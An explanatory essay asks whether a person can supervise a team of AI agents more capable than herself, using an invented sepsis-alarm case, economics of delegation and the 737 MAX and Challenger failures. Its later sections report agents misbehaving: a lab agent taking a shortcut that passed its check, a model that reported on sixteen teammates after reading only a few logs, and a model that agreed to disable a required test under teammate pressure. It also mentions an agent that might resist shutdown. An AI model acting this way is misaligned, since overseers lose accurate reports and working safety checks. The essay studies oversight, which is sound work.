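# Can a person meaningfully supervise a team of AI agents more capable than they are?

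## What does it mean to supervise a team more capable than yourself?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when something goes wrong. The idea developed around systems that give one output at a time, such as a credit score or a reading of a scan, which a person can accept or reject. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner, and makes many small choices along the way. Companies now run agents in teams, sometimes with a single person in charge. That person may know less than the agents about much of the work and will nearly always be slower. Researchers in computer science, law, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether that person can meaningfully supervise the team.

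### The sepsis alarm, an invented case

Suppose a hospital administrator wants an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can often treat if they catch it early. She writes a page of instructions and gives it to nine AI agents. One of them, the coordinator agent (also called an orchestrator), divides the job, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. The other eight write programs. The nine form an agent team, meaning several agents that divide a task, exchange messages or files, and produce one joint result. The administrator is their supervisor because she sets the goal, the hospital relies on her to notice and stop bad work, and she is accountable for the alarm once it runs on the wards. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave a sepsis task to a real team with the same structure.

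The coordinator starts with decomposition, splitting the task into pieces that agents can do and people can review separately. One agent fetches the patient records, one cleans the readings, and one turns them into a risk score. The others handle the nurses' notes, the alarm threshold, paging doctors, the ward display, and the tests. The coordinator writes a specification for each piece, stating what it must do.

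Now suppose the cleaning program discards blood-pressure readings too low to be plausible, because loose cuffs produce a lot of them. The scoring program treats a missing reading as normal, because staff mostly skip measurements on patients who look well. Each choice is defensible, and each program meets its specification. Together, they give a reassuring score to a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed. This is a team-level behaviour, meaning a property of the joint result, or of the agents' interaction, that no single piece shows.

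### Four kinds of capability gap

The administrator's team can exceed her in depth of skill, breadth across fields, speed and volume of work. The gap in depth is the familiar one. The scoring agent may use statistics that she could not follow even after a month of study, so she would need a statistician to check the agent's work.

The team can exceed her in breadth even if she has enough depth to check each part of its work. Suppose she is a former intensive-care nurse who has taught herself some programming and statistics, and could check any one of the eight programs with an afternoon and a textbook. The team still exceeds her because the alarm combines critical-care medicine, statistics, database engineering and interface design, and its fault arises where two of these fields meet. To find it, she has to consider the cleaning rule and the scoring rule together. At an afternoon each, checking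 the eight programs would take her under two weeks, and checking all 28 pairs would add more than five. Some faults appear only when three programs interact.

Pausing the agents solves the problem of speed, but not of volume. She can make them wait if they change the live alarm faster than she can look, but if they have written forty thousand lines of code, a pause leaves her with just as much to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, illustrates the scale with a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this two-sentence question. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

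In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more work than people can oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. Part of their evidence is testimony from people who could read the work but now rarely do, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A few such remarks cannot establish how common the habit is, but they show that people qualified to check the work may still not check it, so hiring better-qualified supervisors may not be enough.

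### When supervision is more than a title

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, an administrator who approves everything provides no real oversight, because her approvals do not reduce harm. Passi and Singh call such oversight nominal because it gives a person a pause button or an approval prompt without the conditions they need to use it.

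Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most careful statement of those conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

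A supervisor first needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The administrator has this power if she can send a program back or refuse to install the alarm. She lacks it if the coordinator installs each program after an hour whether or not she has approved it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference, such as withholding approval in this case, a pseudo-option. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a launch the hospital has already announced.

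She also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation in which she decides. A capability gap weakens supervision mainly by limiting this knowledge. She does not need to understand how the score weighs forty variables, but she does need to know that a discarded reading counts as a normal one, and she will not learn that from eight reports of passed tests.

The third condition, self-control, is the ability to decide on a course and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal mind would wander. The administrator who reaches her fortieth approval request at the end of a shift is in a similar state, and her case is typical because human attention is limited.

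The last condition is fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. If the hospital judges her by whether she meets the launch date, or by how rarely the alarm wakes a doctor for nothing, she has reasons not to investigate a doubt. Narrowing the capability gap would not remove those reasons.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The person in charge needs to know more about an alarm that could miss dying patients than about a display that could show the wrong font. Sterz and colleagues admit that this leaves a good deal open, and nobody can tell from the administrator's job description whether her supervision is real. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, suggests measuring how often the reviewer succeeds in practice. The hospital could plant ten faults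 in the programs and count how many she finds.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an administrator who had no way of learning about the discarded readings was not morally responsible for the deaths they caused, though the hospital may well blame her. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. But Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand must answer for what her agents do, whether or not she was at fault.

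Baum and colleagues argue that the administrator faces a dilemma. Reviewing every action would take away the autonomy that made the agents worth using, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she learns of a harm after it has happened. They therefore move much of her work to before the agents start, when she sets rules, priorities and conditions under which they must stop and ask, and to after they finish, when she inspects the outcome and revises the rules. The rule "Never score a patient as well on the strength of a missing reading" would have prevented the fault, but she would have had to think of it beforehand. A team with greater breadth than hers will create some dangers that she can't foresee, and rules set in advance won't protect against those.

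*The Oversight Fallacy* makes a sceptical case about oversight in practice. It argues that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time. In the agent products the paper examined, builders supplied plenty of ways to intervene and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation. A usable account of what an agent has done is harder to design than a confirmation prompt. The findings come from interviews and from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so they give little indication of how widespread this neglect is. The argument that knowledge and observation must come before intervention still holds, because a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The paper concludes that users remain necessary to oversight but cannot carry it out alone, and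 that the companies that build and deploy agents have to create the conditions for it.

### Checking the result and checking the process

The administrator can look for faults in both the agents' process and their result. She checks the process mainly by reading their transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning, messages and actions. She checks the result by testing what they delivered, without considering how they produced it.

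Checking a result can be far easier than producing it. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, but checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. The solver must search many candidates while the checker tests only one, and the gap grows with the size of the problem. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. The advantage is even greater with a machine-checked proof, because a computer can confirm it without repeating the search that found it.

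AI assistance can also make a hard check easier. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observed that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but can much more easily confirm or dismiss a possible bug that a second model points out.

The sepsis alarm can't be checked this way. Multiplying the factors shows whether a factorisation is correct, but an alarm has to work for every patient who will ever come onto the ward, and no finite set of tests covers them all. Suppose the administrator asks for an alarm that catches 95 percent of cases and tries it on the records of 100 past patients who had sepsis. It catches 95 but misses the only five whose blood pressure had collapsed. The alarm passes, although the test measured only something close to what she wanted. *The Verification Horizon* describes this as normal for software written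 by agents, and treats every check that people can build as a stand-in for what they intend.

A result can be right even when the method behind it is wrong. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, which is why it matters to check the process. But checking takes time. Reading five agents' messages about one geography question took half an hour, which suggests how long it would take to read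 nine agents' messages about an alarm.

### Scalable oversight and the two answers

Scalable oversight is the research field concerned with supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as reliable supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. One of their examples is whether people with no medical training could, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, get a model to give only appropriate medical advice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the main methods: having models debate before a weaker judge, using written principles so that AI feedback can replace some human judgement, supervising intermediate steps, and splitting hard evaluations into simpler ones. Which method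 works best for agents in real use is unknown, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls any ranking premature because much of the evidence is theoretical or comes from mathematics and coding, where steps often have verifiable answers. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Splitting an evaluation into smaller ones is the method most relevant to agent teams, and it offers the hopeful answer to the administrator's problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person divides that question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risk, and keeps dividing until they reach questions as simple as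 what comparable projects cost to build. Copies of a model answer the small questions, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. The scheme works only if a person with several copies of the model does better, even slightly, than one copy alone.

The administrator might work this way by first asking "Is the alarm safe?" and then "Which patients does it miss?", followed by "What score does a patient get when a reading is missing?" and "Which readings does the cleaning program throw away?" She can judge the answers to the last two questions without reading code, and comparing those answers reveals the fault.

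Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They state that these experiments do not show whether people can divide real tasks well. They cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals, as broader support. That comparison supports the claim that dividing work can improve it, but does not show that the person at the top can tell when the result is worse.

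The opposing view is that breaking the work into pieces hides the danger, because each reviewer looks at only one piece and the danger lies in how the pieces interact. Passi and Singh note that agent teams can fail through their communication, such as when one agent passes incomplete information to another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that "alignment does not compose by default", where alignment means behaving as the developers specified.

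The central question is whether splitting a team's work keeps it checkable or hides what the team does as a whole. The answer depends largely on who splits the work and why. In the 2018 scheme, a person divides the question to judge the answer, at least at first. The administrator's coordinator divided the job to get it built, with one program per piece. No piece covered what happens to a discarded reading, and nobody asked, although the administrator could have understood the answer.

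## How do managers get good work from experts they cannot judge?

Managers had to supervise experts they could not judge long before AI. Administrators who cannot read a scan manage radiology departments, and company directors approve accounts that few of them could have prepared. Economists treat such arrangements as principal-agent problems, in which a principal, or boss, delegates work to an agent. In this older sense, an agent can be a surgeon, a law firm or a piece of software. The principal is in trouble when the agent knows things the principal does not and has different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that teams of AI agents can meet both conditions.

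### Hidden information and hidden effort

Suppose the administrator were hiring a software firm to build the sepsis alarm. The firm's engineers can tell whether the job will cost them $300,000 or $500,000, but she can't. To be sure the firm accepts, she has to offer $500,000. If the job costs $300,000, the firm keeps $200,000 more than it would have settled for. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. The firm can collect it only because neither she nor any rival firm can tell what the job will cost.

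Effort can be hidden too. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a miner whose employer sees how much gold he finds but not how hard he digs. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Digging hard doubles the chance of a good find, from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to dig hard, and the employer makes $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a good find is just enough to make digging hard worth his while, and it raises the employer's average to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

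The bonus works without anyone watching the miner only because his employer can recognise gold. The administrator is worse off because her alarm passed its test despite its fault, so a bonus for passing would have rewarded faulty work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow on why this is normal. A boss chooses an agent for specialised knowledge, and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

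### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The boss also looks into them, as far as her time allows, and can always overrule him.

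If the manager has found out what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and the expert's advice makes no difference. If she has found out nothing, she approves his favourite, which suits her fairly well on average because their interests partly overlap. Picking a project herself would be dangerous, because some are very bad and she can't tell them apart, and refusing everything would get her nothing. Suppose she informs herself about one decision in ten, and he about nine in ten. She has formal authority over every decision but makes the real choice in 10 percent of them. In 81 percent she approves his recommendation, and in the remaining 9 percent neither of them knows anything and no project goes ahead.

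Before she counts the cost of her own investigation, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where E and e are the chances that she and her subordinate find out what they need, B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α is the share of that value she gets, on average, from his favourite. Say B is 100 and α is 0.8. If he finds out what he needs nine times in ten, signing everything brings her 72, and knowing everything herself would add 28. If he always finds out, and α is 0.95, knowing everything would add only 5. The abler her subordinate and the closer his aims are to hers, the less a rational boss will check. The reasoning is sound as long as she knows α. In the model she does, but the administrator has to guess it from work that she cannot judge.

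In the model, a boss with more subordinates learns less about each, and she investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from hers also gains by withholding information that would help her investigate, because she might overrule him if she were informed. She can let him go ahead and stop the project later, much as Baum and colleagues suggest reviewing outcomes afterwards, but stopping a project that has begun is expensive, so she will do it only to avoid a large loss.

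Aghion and Tirole find that a boss's ignorance has one advantage, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. They conclude that the best-run firm therefore keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded. An AI agent has no obvious reason to work less hard when a person might overrule it, so a supervisor of AI agents probably has the disadvantages of ignorance without this benefit.

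A footnote in the paper describes how she can still protect herself. If one of the projects would lose her money, and the subordinate can show her facts she can verify without effort, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't the losing project. She still can't tell which of the others is best for her, but she avoids the loss. The administrator could likewise refuse to install the alarm until the coordinator proves that no patient gets a reassuring score because of a missing reading. Like a rule set in advance, demanding proof protects a manager only against dangers she can foresee. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with tax inspection, where both sides know beforehand what counts as cheating and more checking produces better behaviour.

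### Passing hard problems upward

Many organisations avoid this problem by putting the people who know most at the top. Luis Garicano modelled such knowledge hierarchies in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extended his model to AI. In the model, people can solve any problem whose difficulty is below their level of knowledge. If difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a worker at 0.6 solves six problems in ten and passes the other four to someone who knows more. Experts' scarce time then goes only to problems that others could not solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job similarly in 1924, saying he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

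*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Hubbard, fits a model of this kind to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, and estimates that working in hierarchies raised their output by at least 30 percent.

Putting the administrator in charge of agents that know more than she does reverses this arrangement. If knowledge is measured on a single scale, she has nothing to do as their boss. A boss at 0.5 can't solve a problem that an agent at 0.9 can't, so there is no point in passing it up to her. When Ide and Talamàs add advanced AI to the model, the least knowledgeable people turn to AI for help, so AI takes the senior expert's place.

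The model also relies on workers noticing when they are stuck, because that is when they pass a problem up. In the sepsis team, the cleaning agent and the scoring agent each solved the problem it had, so neither was stuck and nothing reached the administrator.

A manager may still have something to contribute, because knowledge doesn't really lie on one scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people and AI as having two kinds of knowledge, and a problem may require both. Suppose a problem requires a knowledge level of 0.7 in intensive care and 0.9 in statistics. A manager who used to be a nurse, at 0.8 and 0.3, doesn't know enough statistics, and an AI agent at 0.6 and 0.95 doesn't know enough about intensive care, but they can solve the problem together if they can combine what they know. That is a good reason to put a person in charge of a more capable team, but only while she knows something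 relevant better than the team does. She and the agent also have to find out that their problem has both parts.

### Do bosses need to know the work?

Studies of human workplaces suggest that a boss's own expertise matters. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of workers' job satisfaction. One of the survey questions was whether the supervisor could do the worker's job. Cheerful people might end up with competent bosses, so the study also followed the same workers over time. When a worker stayed in the same job and workplace and the supervisor's competence rose, the worker's well-being tended to rise too. That is better evidence than a single survey, but contented workers may also rate their bosses more kindly, and job satisfaction is not the same as good work.

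Amanda Goodall, one of the three, came closer to measuring good work in a 2011 study of American hospitals. She took the 100 top-ranked hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart treatment and surgery) and traced the careers of their 300 chief executives. Hospitals run by physicians tended to rank higher. This correlation does not show that physicians run hospitals better, because the study compares hospitals at one moment and a good hospital may find it easier to attract a physician as its head.

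Neither study explains how a non-expert can manage experts. They suggest that organisations cope with experts partly by promoting some of them, but a hospital has no one to promote who knows more than its AI agents about everything they do. Still, a heart surgeon who heads a hospital can't judge most of what its cancer specialists do either. She probably brings a sense of how medical work goes wrong and which questions to ask, and the former nurse in charge of the sepsis team has some of that.

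### Buying from experts, and waiting for complaints

A customer who takes a car to a garage depends on an expert in much the same way. In a 2011 experiment with 936 participants, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested what protects such customers. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed a minor or a major treatment, but buyers did not. A seller could provide too little treatment, provide too much, or charge for the major treatment after providing the minor one.

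In theory, either of two rules should have been enough to make the market work. Liability required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the buyer's problem. Verifiability let buyers see which treatment they had received, so sellers could charge only for what they had provided. In practice, liability was crucial, while verifiability made only a minor difference. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable.

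An agent's transcript gives the administrator something like verifiability, since it records what the agent did. The experiment suggests we shouldn't expect too much of such records when the reader can't tell what the job required. Its result on liability is less encouraging than it looks, because the experimenters enforced the rule perfectly by making it impossible for sellers under liability to provide too little. In a hospital, somebody has to establish that the alarm failed before anyone can be held liable.

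In a 1984 paper, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz studied how the US Congress finds out about failures in the government agencies it oversees, which are full of specialists. Congress can conduct what they called police patrols, inspecting a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. It can also rely on fire alarms, which are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend a lot of time on acceptable work and can still miss the violations people care about.

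Complaints would mislead the administrator, however, because she would hear mostly about false alarms. A doctor woken for nothing by the sepsis alarm will complain, but if the software gives a dying patient a reassuring score, the family and the staff may never suspect it. She might well respond to the complaints by telling the agents to make the score less sensitive. She needs regular audits for harms that the people affected can't recognise, and the quality of those audits depends on how well the auditor can judge the findings.

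### Are smarter agents worse agents?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that smarter experts would take more advantage of bosses who know less than they do. He was answering Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 scheme for dividing hard questions, who had warned that people could gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals.

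Hanson bases his argument on economic research about delegation. Delegation gets harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden, outcomes are noisy, the parties are impatient or dislike risk, the agent is hard to replace, or agents can easily coordinate with one another. Research has not found that it gets harder when agents are more intelligent. The standard models assume agents who reason perfectly, and so are as smart as possible, yet the agents in these models usually earn modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing abler people. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is a special case has to show why.

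Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same literature and found very little about bosses who are less capable than their agents. The models generally assume that both the boss and the agent reason perfectly. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several economists, including specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the boss reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the boss knows every action available to the agent but can't observe which one he takes. Small changes in the models' assumptions can completely change their results, so a finding about car salesmen or executives may not carry over to AI. Carlier and Davidson thought the existing models offered little evidence either way on whether smarter agents are worse, but hoped that new ones could estimate how large the rents of AI agents might be.

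Hanson found this criticism too easy, since one can complain about the assumptions of any theory in any field. He added that ordinary bosses are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that if models that ignored this were missing much, economists would have had every reason to write better ones. Carlier and Davidson replied that a few models include this unawareness but teach little, because their results follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the boss has overlooked.

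Carlier and Davidson are right about the evidence. A model that assumes the boss knows all of the agent's options does not fit the administrator, because it had not occurred to her that a program might treat a missing reading as normal. Hanson is right that intelligence alone need not make an agent worse, and his list is useful for examining a particular team. Her agents are easy to replace, which counts in her favour. But they do far more than she can see, they can coordinate easily, and the outcome she cares about is rare and hard to measure. Hanson's claim holds "all else equal", but a team that becomes more capable usually also does more work that its boss can't follow.

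The young monarch also has the help of a court, which usually contains rival advisers who would gladly expose each other and ministers with their own reputations and fortunes to protect. Whether a boss with AI agents has similar checks matters more than how clever the agents are.

### Rewards for a team of AI agents

Recent papers apply the theory directly to teams of AI agents. Rauba and colleagues point out that the boss may itself be an AI model. In the sepsis team, the coordinator reports to the administrator and manages the other eight agents, so information can be lost twice before it reaches the administrator. Each agent works from its own limited text, which the coordinator does not automatically see. Nobody can reliably read an agent's aims from the numbers inside the model, and its written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a decision. Like Baum and colleagues,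 Rauba and colleagues argue that watching everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents a designer should use and how strongly to reward them. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort,

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + ε,

and each agent's reward depends partly on y. The error ε has variance G(n)σ², where σ² reflects how hard performance is to measure and G(n) grows faster than the number of agents, n. The agents dislike unpredictable rewards, so the designer has to compensate them for noise. For a team of a given size, the best reward per unit of y is

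b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²),

where q is the price of a unit of output, r the agents' aversion to risk and c their cost of effort.

Ray proves that a designer who measures badly should shrink the team if she can, and that she then has less need to weaken the rewards. If G(n) is proportional to a power of n, the rewards need not change at all. For example, if G(n) is proportional to n² and σ² rises fourfold, the best team size halves, say from twelve agents to six, and the best reward remains q/2.

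Ray's model doesn't justify telling the administrator to use fewer agents if she can't measure their work well. The model assumes that measurement errors are random and average out to zero, but hers were not random. A more precise version of her test would still have left out what the five missed patients had in common.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may be an AI agent, that can spend effort on reducing the noise. For a given reward, this supervisor monitors harder as the team grows, because its own pay depends on the same noisy measure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 was asked to check its teammates' work for misconduct and sometimes did the reverse, looking at only a few logs from a team of sixteen before reporting on all of them. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers, since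 each makes the other more valuable. By that reasoning, a company should give its strongest agents to its best supervisors rather than to whoever is available.

All of this assumes that agents respond to rewards. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective, which arguably makes AI agents closer to the economist's ideal agent than people are. Kolt doubts it because an AI agent has no use for money by default, and a developer who gave it one would create the conflict of interest that a bonus is supposed to cure. Kolt also argues that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, which a bonus can't fix.

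The sepsis fault fits Kolt's description, since none of the agents was avoiding work. The agent in the fruit-fly laboratory is harder to classify, because measuring one fly instead of a group saves effort, as shirking does, whether or not the agent had anything like a motive. In either case, the administrator cannot offer her agents a bonus. Any incentives they have come mostly from their training, which the developer finished before she gave them the job.

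### What is left when the experts are copies

Human managers have always relied on more than pay. They also count on experts' fear of being sued, their concern for their reputations and careers, and the opinions of other experts. Suppose all nine agents in the sepsis team are copies of one AI model.

A surgeon who harms a patient can lose her savings and her licence, but an AI agent has neither, and Kolt notes that it is unclear how fines or prison could deter one. Under the common law, someone who passes part of a job to a subagent is responsible to the boss for what the subagent does, but an AI coordinator has no money to pay damages. Liability can still fall on the hospital, the administrator or the developer. Holding the developer liable may improve the model, since the developer can retrain it, but first someone has to trace a death to the way two programs interacted. Liability may also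 weaken as teams grow. Aghion and Tirole report a view among legal specialists that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities or agents, because they then have more real control. By that reasoning, an administrator overseeing nine agents would bear less liability than one overseeing a single agent.

Reputation still matters with AI agents, though it is attached to the developer rather than to each copy of a model. Kolt cites an argument that developers may be very sensitive to reputational damage. Copies also share a track record, so a fault that one hospital discovers is evidence about the same model everywhere. Thousands of users can gain more experience with a model in a month than a surgeon's colleagues gain with her in her lifetime. But that record includes only the failures somebody noticed, and a new version of the model may behave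 differently.

The prospect of promotion helps keep human experts honest, and their managers learn whom to trust by giving them increasingly difficult work over the years. An agent that stops running when the job is done lacks that incentive. Threatening to switch it off would be a poor substitute because, as Kolt warns, an agent designed to value its own freedom would have a reason to resist. But the hospital can try a model on small jobs before giving it large ones, and much of what the staff learn about one copy applies to the others.

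Copies of a model are least useful for second opinions. When surgeons who trained in different places agree about a patient, each has had a separate chance to spot a mistake, but copies of a model learned from the same data and may well miss the same things. Agreement among teammates can also sway an agent that would otherwise refuse. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* describes a software task in which a teammate asks the model to approve disabling a required test. Opus 5.5 agreed in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four, eight or sixteen supported the request, though the safety rule hadn't changed. Three other models, Astra, Sol and Argon, never agreed. An administrator who wants a second opinion would do better to ask a different model, or a statistician, than to count how many of her agents approve.

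Because the model can be copied, the administrator can run a check that isn't possible with human experts. She can have the model write the cleaning program twenty times from the same specification and compare the results. She learns nothing if all twenty versions discard very low blood-pressure readings, but if eleven discard them and nine keep them, she can see that there was a decision to make and ask a doctor about it without reading any code.

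## Why have organisations missed dangers when every part had been reviewed?

Every program in the sepsis team met its specification, but the alarm still failed. Accident investigators have documented similar failures among human experts, in organisations with far more reviewers than the administrator has. Two of the best-documented cases are the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the space shuttle Challenger. Boeing and its regulator divided the airliner's safety review among many documents and people, and NASA reviewed a fault in the shuttle one flight at a time.

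### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added a software function called MCAS. When the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS acted on only one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

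The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted.

The rules divided the review from the start, because Boeing applied to amend an existing certificate and nobody had to reassess parts of the plane that the changes did not affect. The panel judged that this procedure worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Many documents were revised from papers about the previous model, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Boeing's engineers recorded important assumptions in internal analysis sheets, but the FAA received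 only a summary, too late to influence the design.

The FAA also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who act on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers. The SCC (2020), a special committee that reviewed the certification for the US transportation secretary, counted 93 detailed certification plans. The FAA at first kept responsibility for 58 of them, then delegated more as it grew comfortable with the project. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it also delegated safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept.

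Meanwhile, Boeing was changing MCAS, which it had first intended for sharp turns at high speed. It had analysed the software's failures on that basis in version C of the requirements. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in version D, and the FAA certified version E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after version C. Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

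Other gaps had similar causes. In Boeing's analysis of combined failures, the worst case for the angle sensors was that one stopped working while the other gave false readings. The engineers had already rated that case catastrophic, so they did not reopen the analysis when they added MCAS, although a single false reading could now push the nose down. They also assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about one degree in that time. They reasoned that if the pilots corrected this each time, repeated activations would be no worse than a single activation. But Boeing never fully assessed how a crew would cope when a bad sensor set off MCAS and several cockpit warnings together.

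Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel believed that if technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

Investigators disagree about how far Boeing acted in good faith. The SCC found that Boeing and the FAA had tried in good faith to comply with the rules, and that they had jointly accepted many detailed safety assessments. It wrote that no overall assessment of the risk in operation "was required, or presented". The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) also found that both had followed the established process. But Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a "culture of concealment"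 at Boeing. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing also did not disclose the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the outcome "catastrophic".

The House found that people at Boeing had noticed parts of the danger, so dividing the review only partly explains why it was missed. But the division made their silence much more harmful, because an FAA engineer who had one fragment of the description could not have worked out the rest.

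### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring.

Warnings began before the shuttle flew. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. In a January 1979 memo, NASA engineers called the manufacturer's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. As the damage recurred, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, increased the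 amount they considered acceptable.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how competent people could do this. Through what she calls the normalisation of deviance, people gradually come to treat departures from a design as normal. After the first erosion, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and flew again. They then took erosion of a familiar kind as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, so the engineers thought that their fixes had worked.

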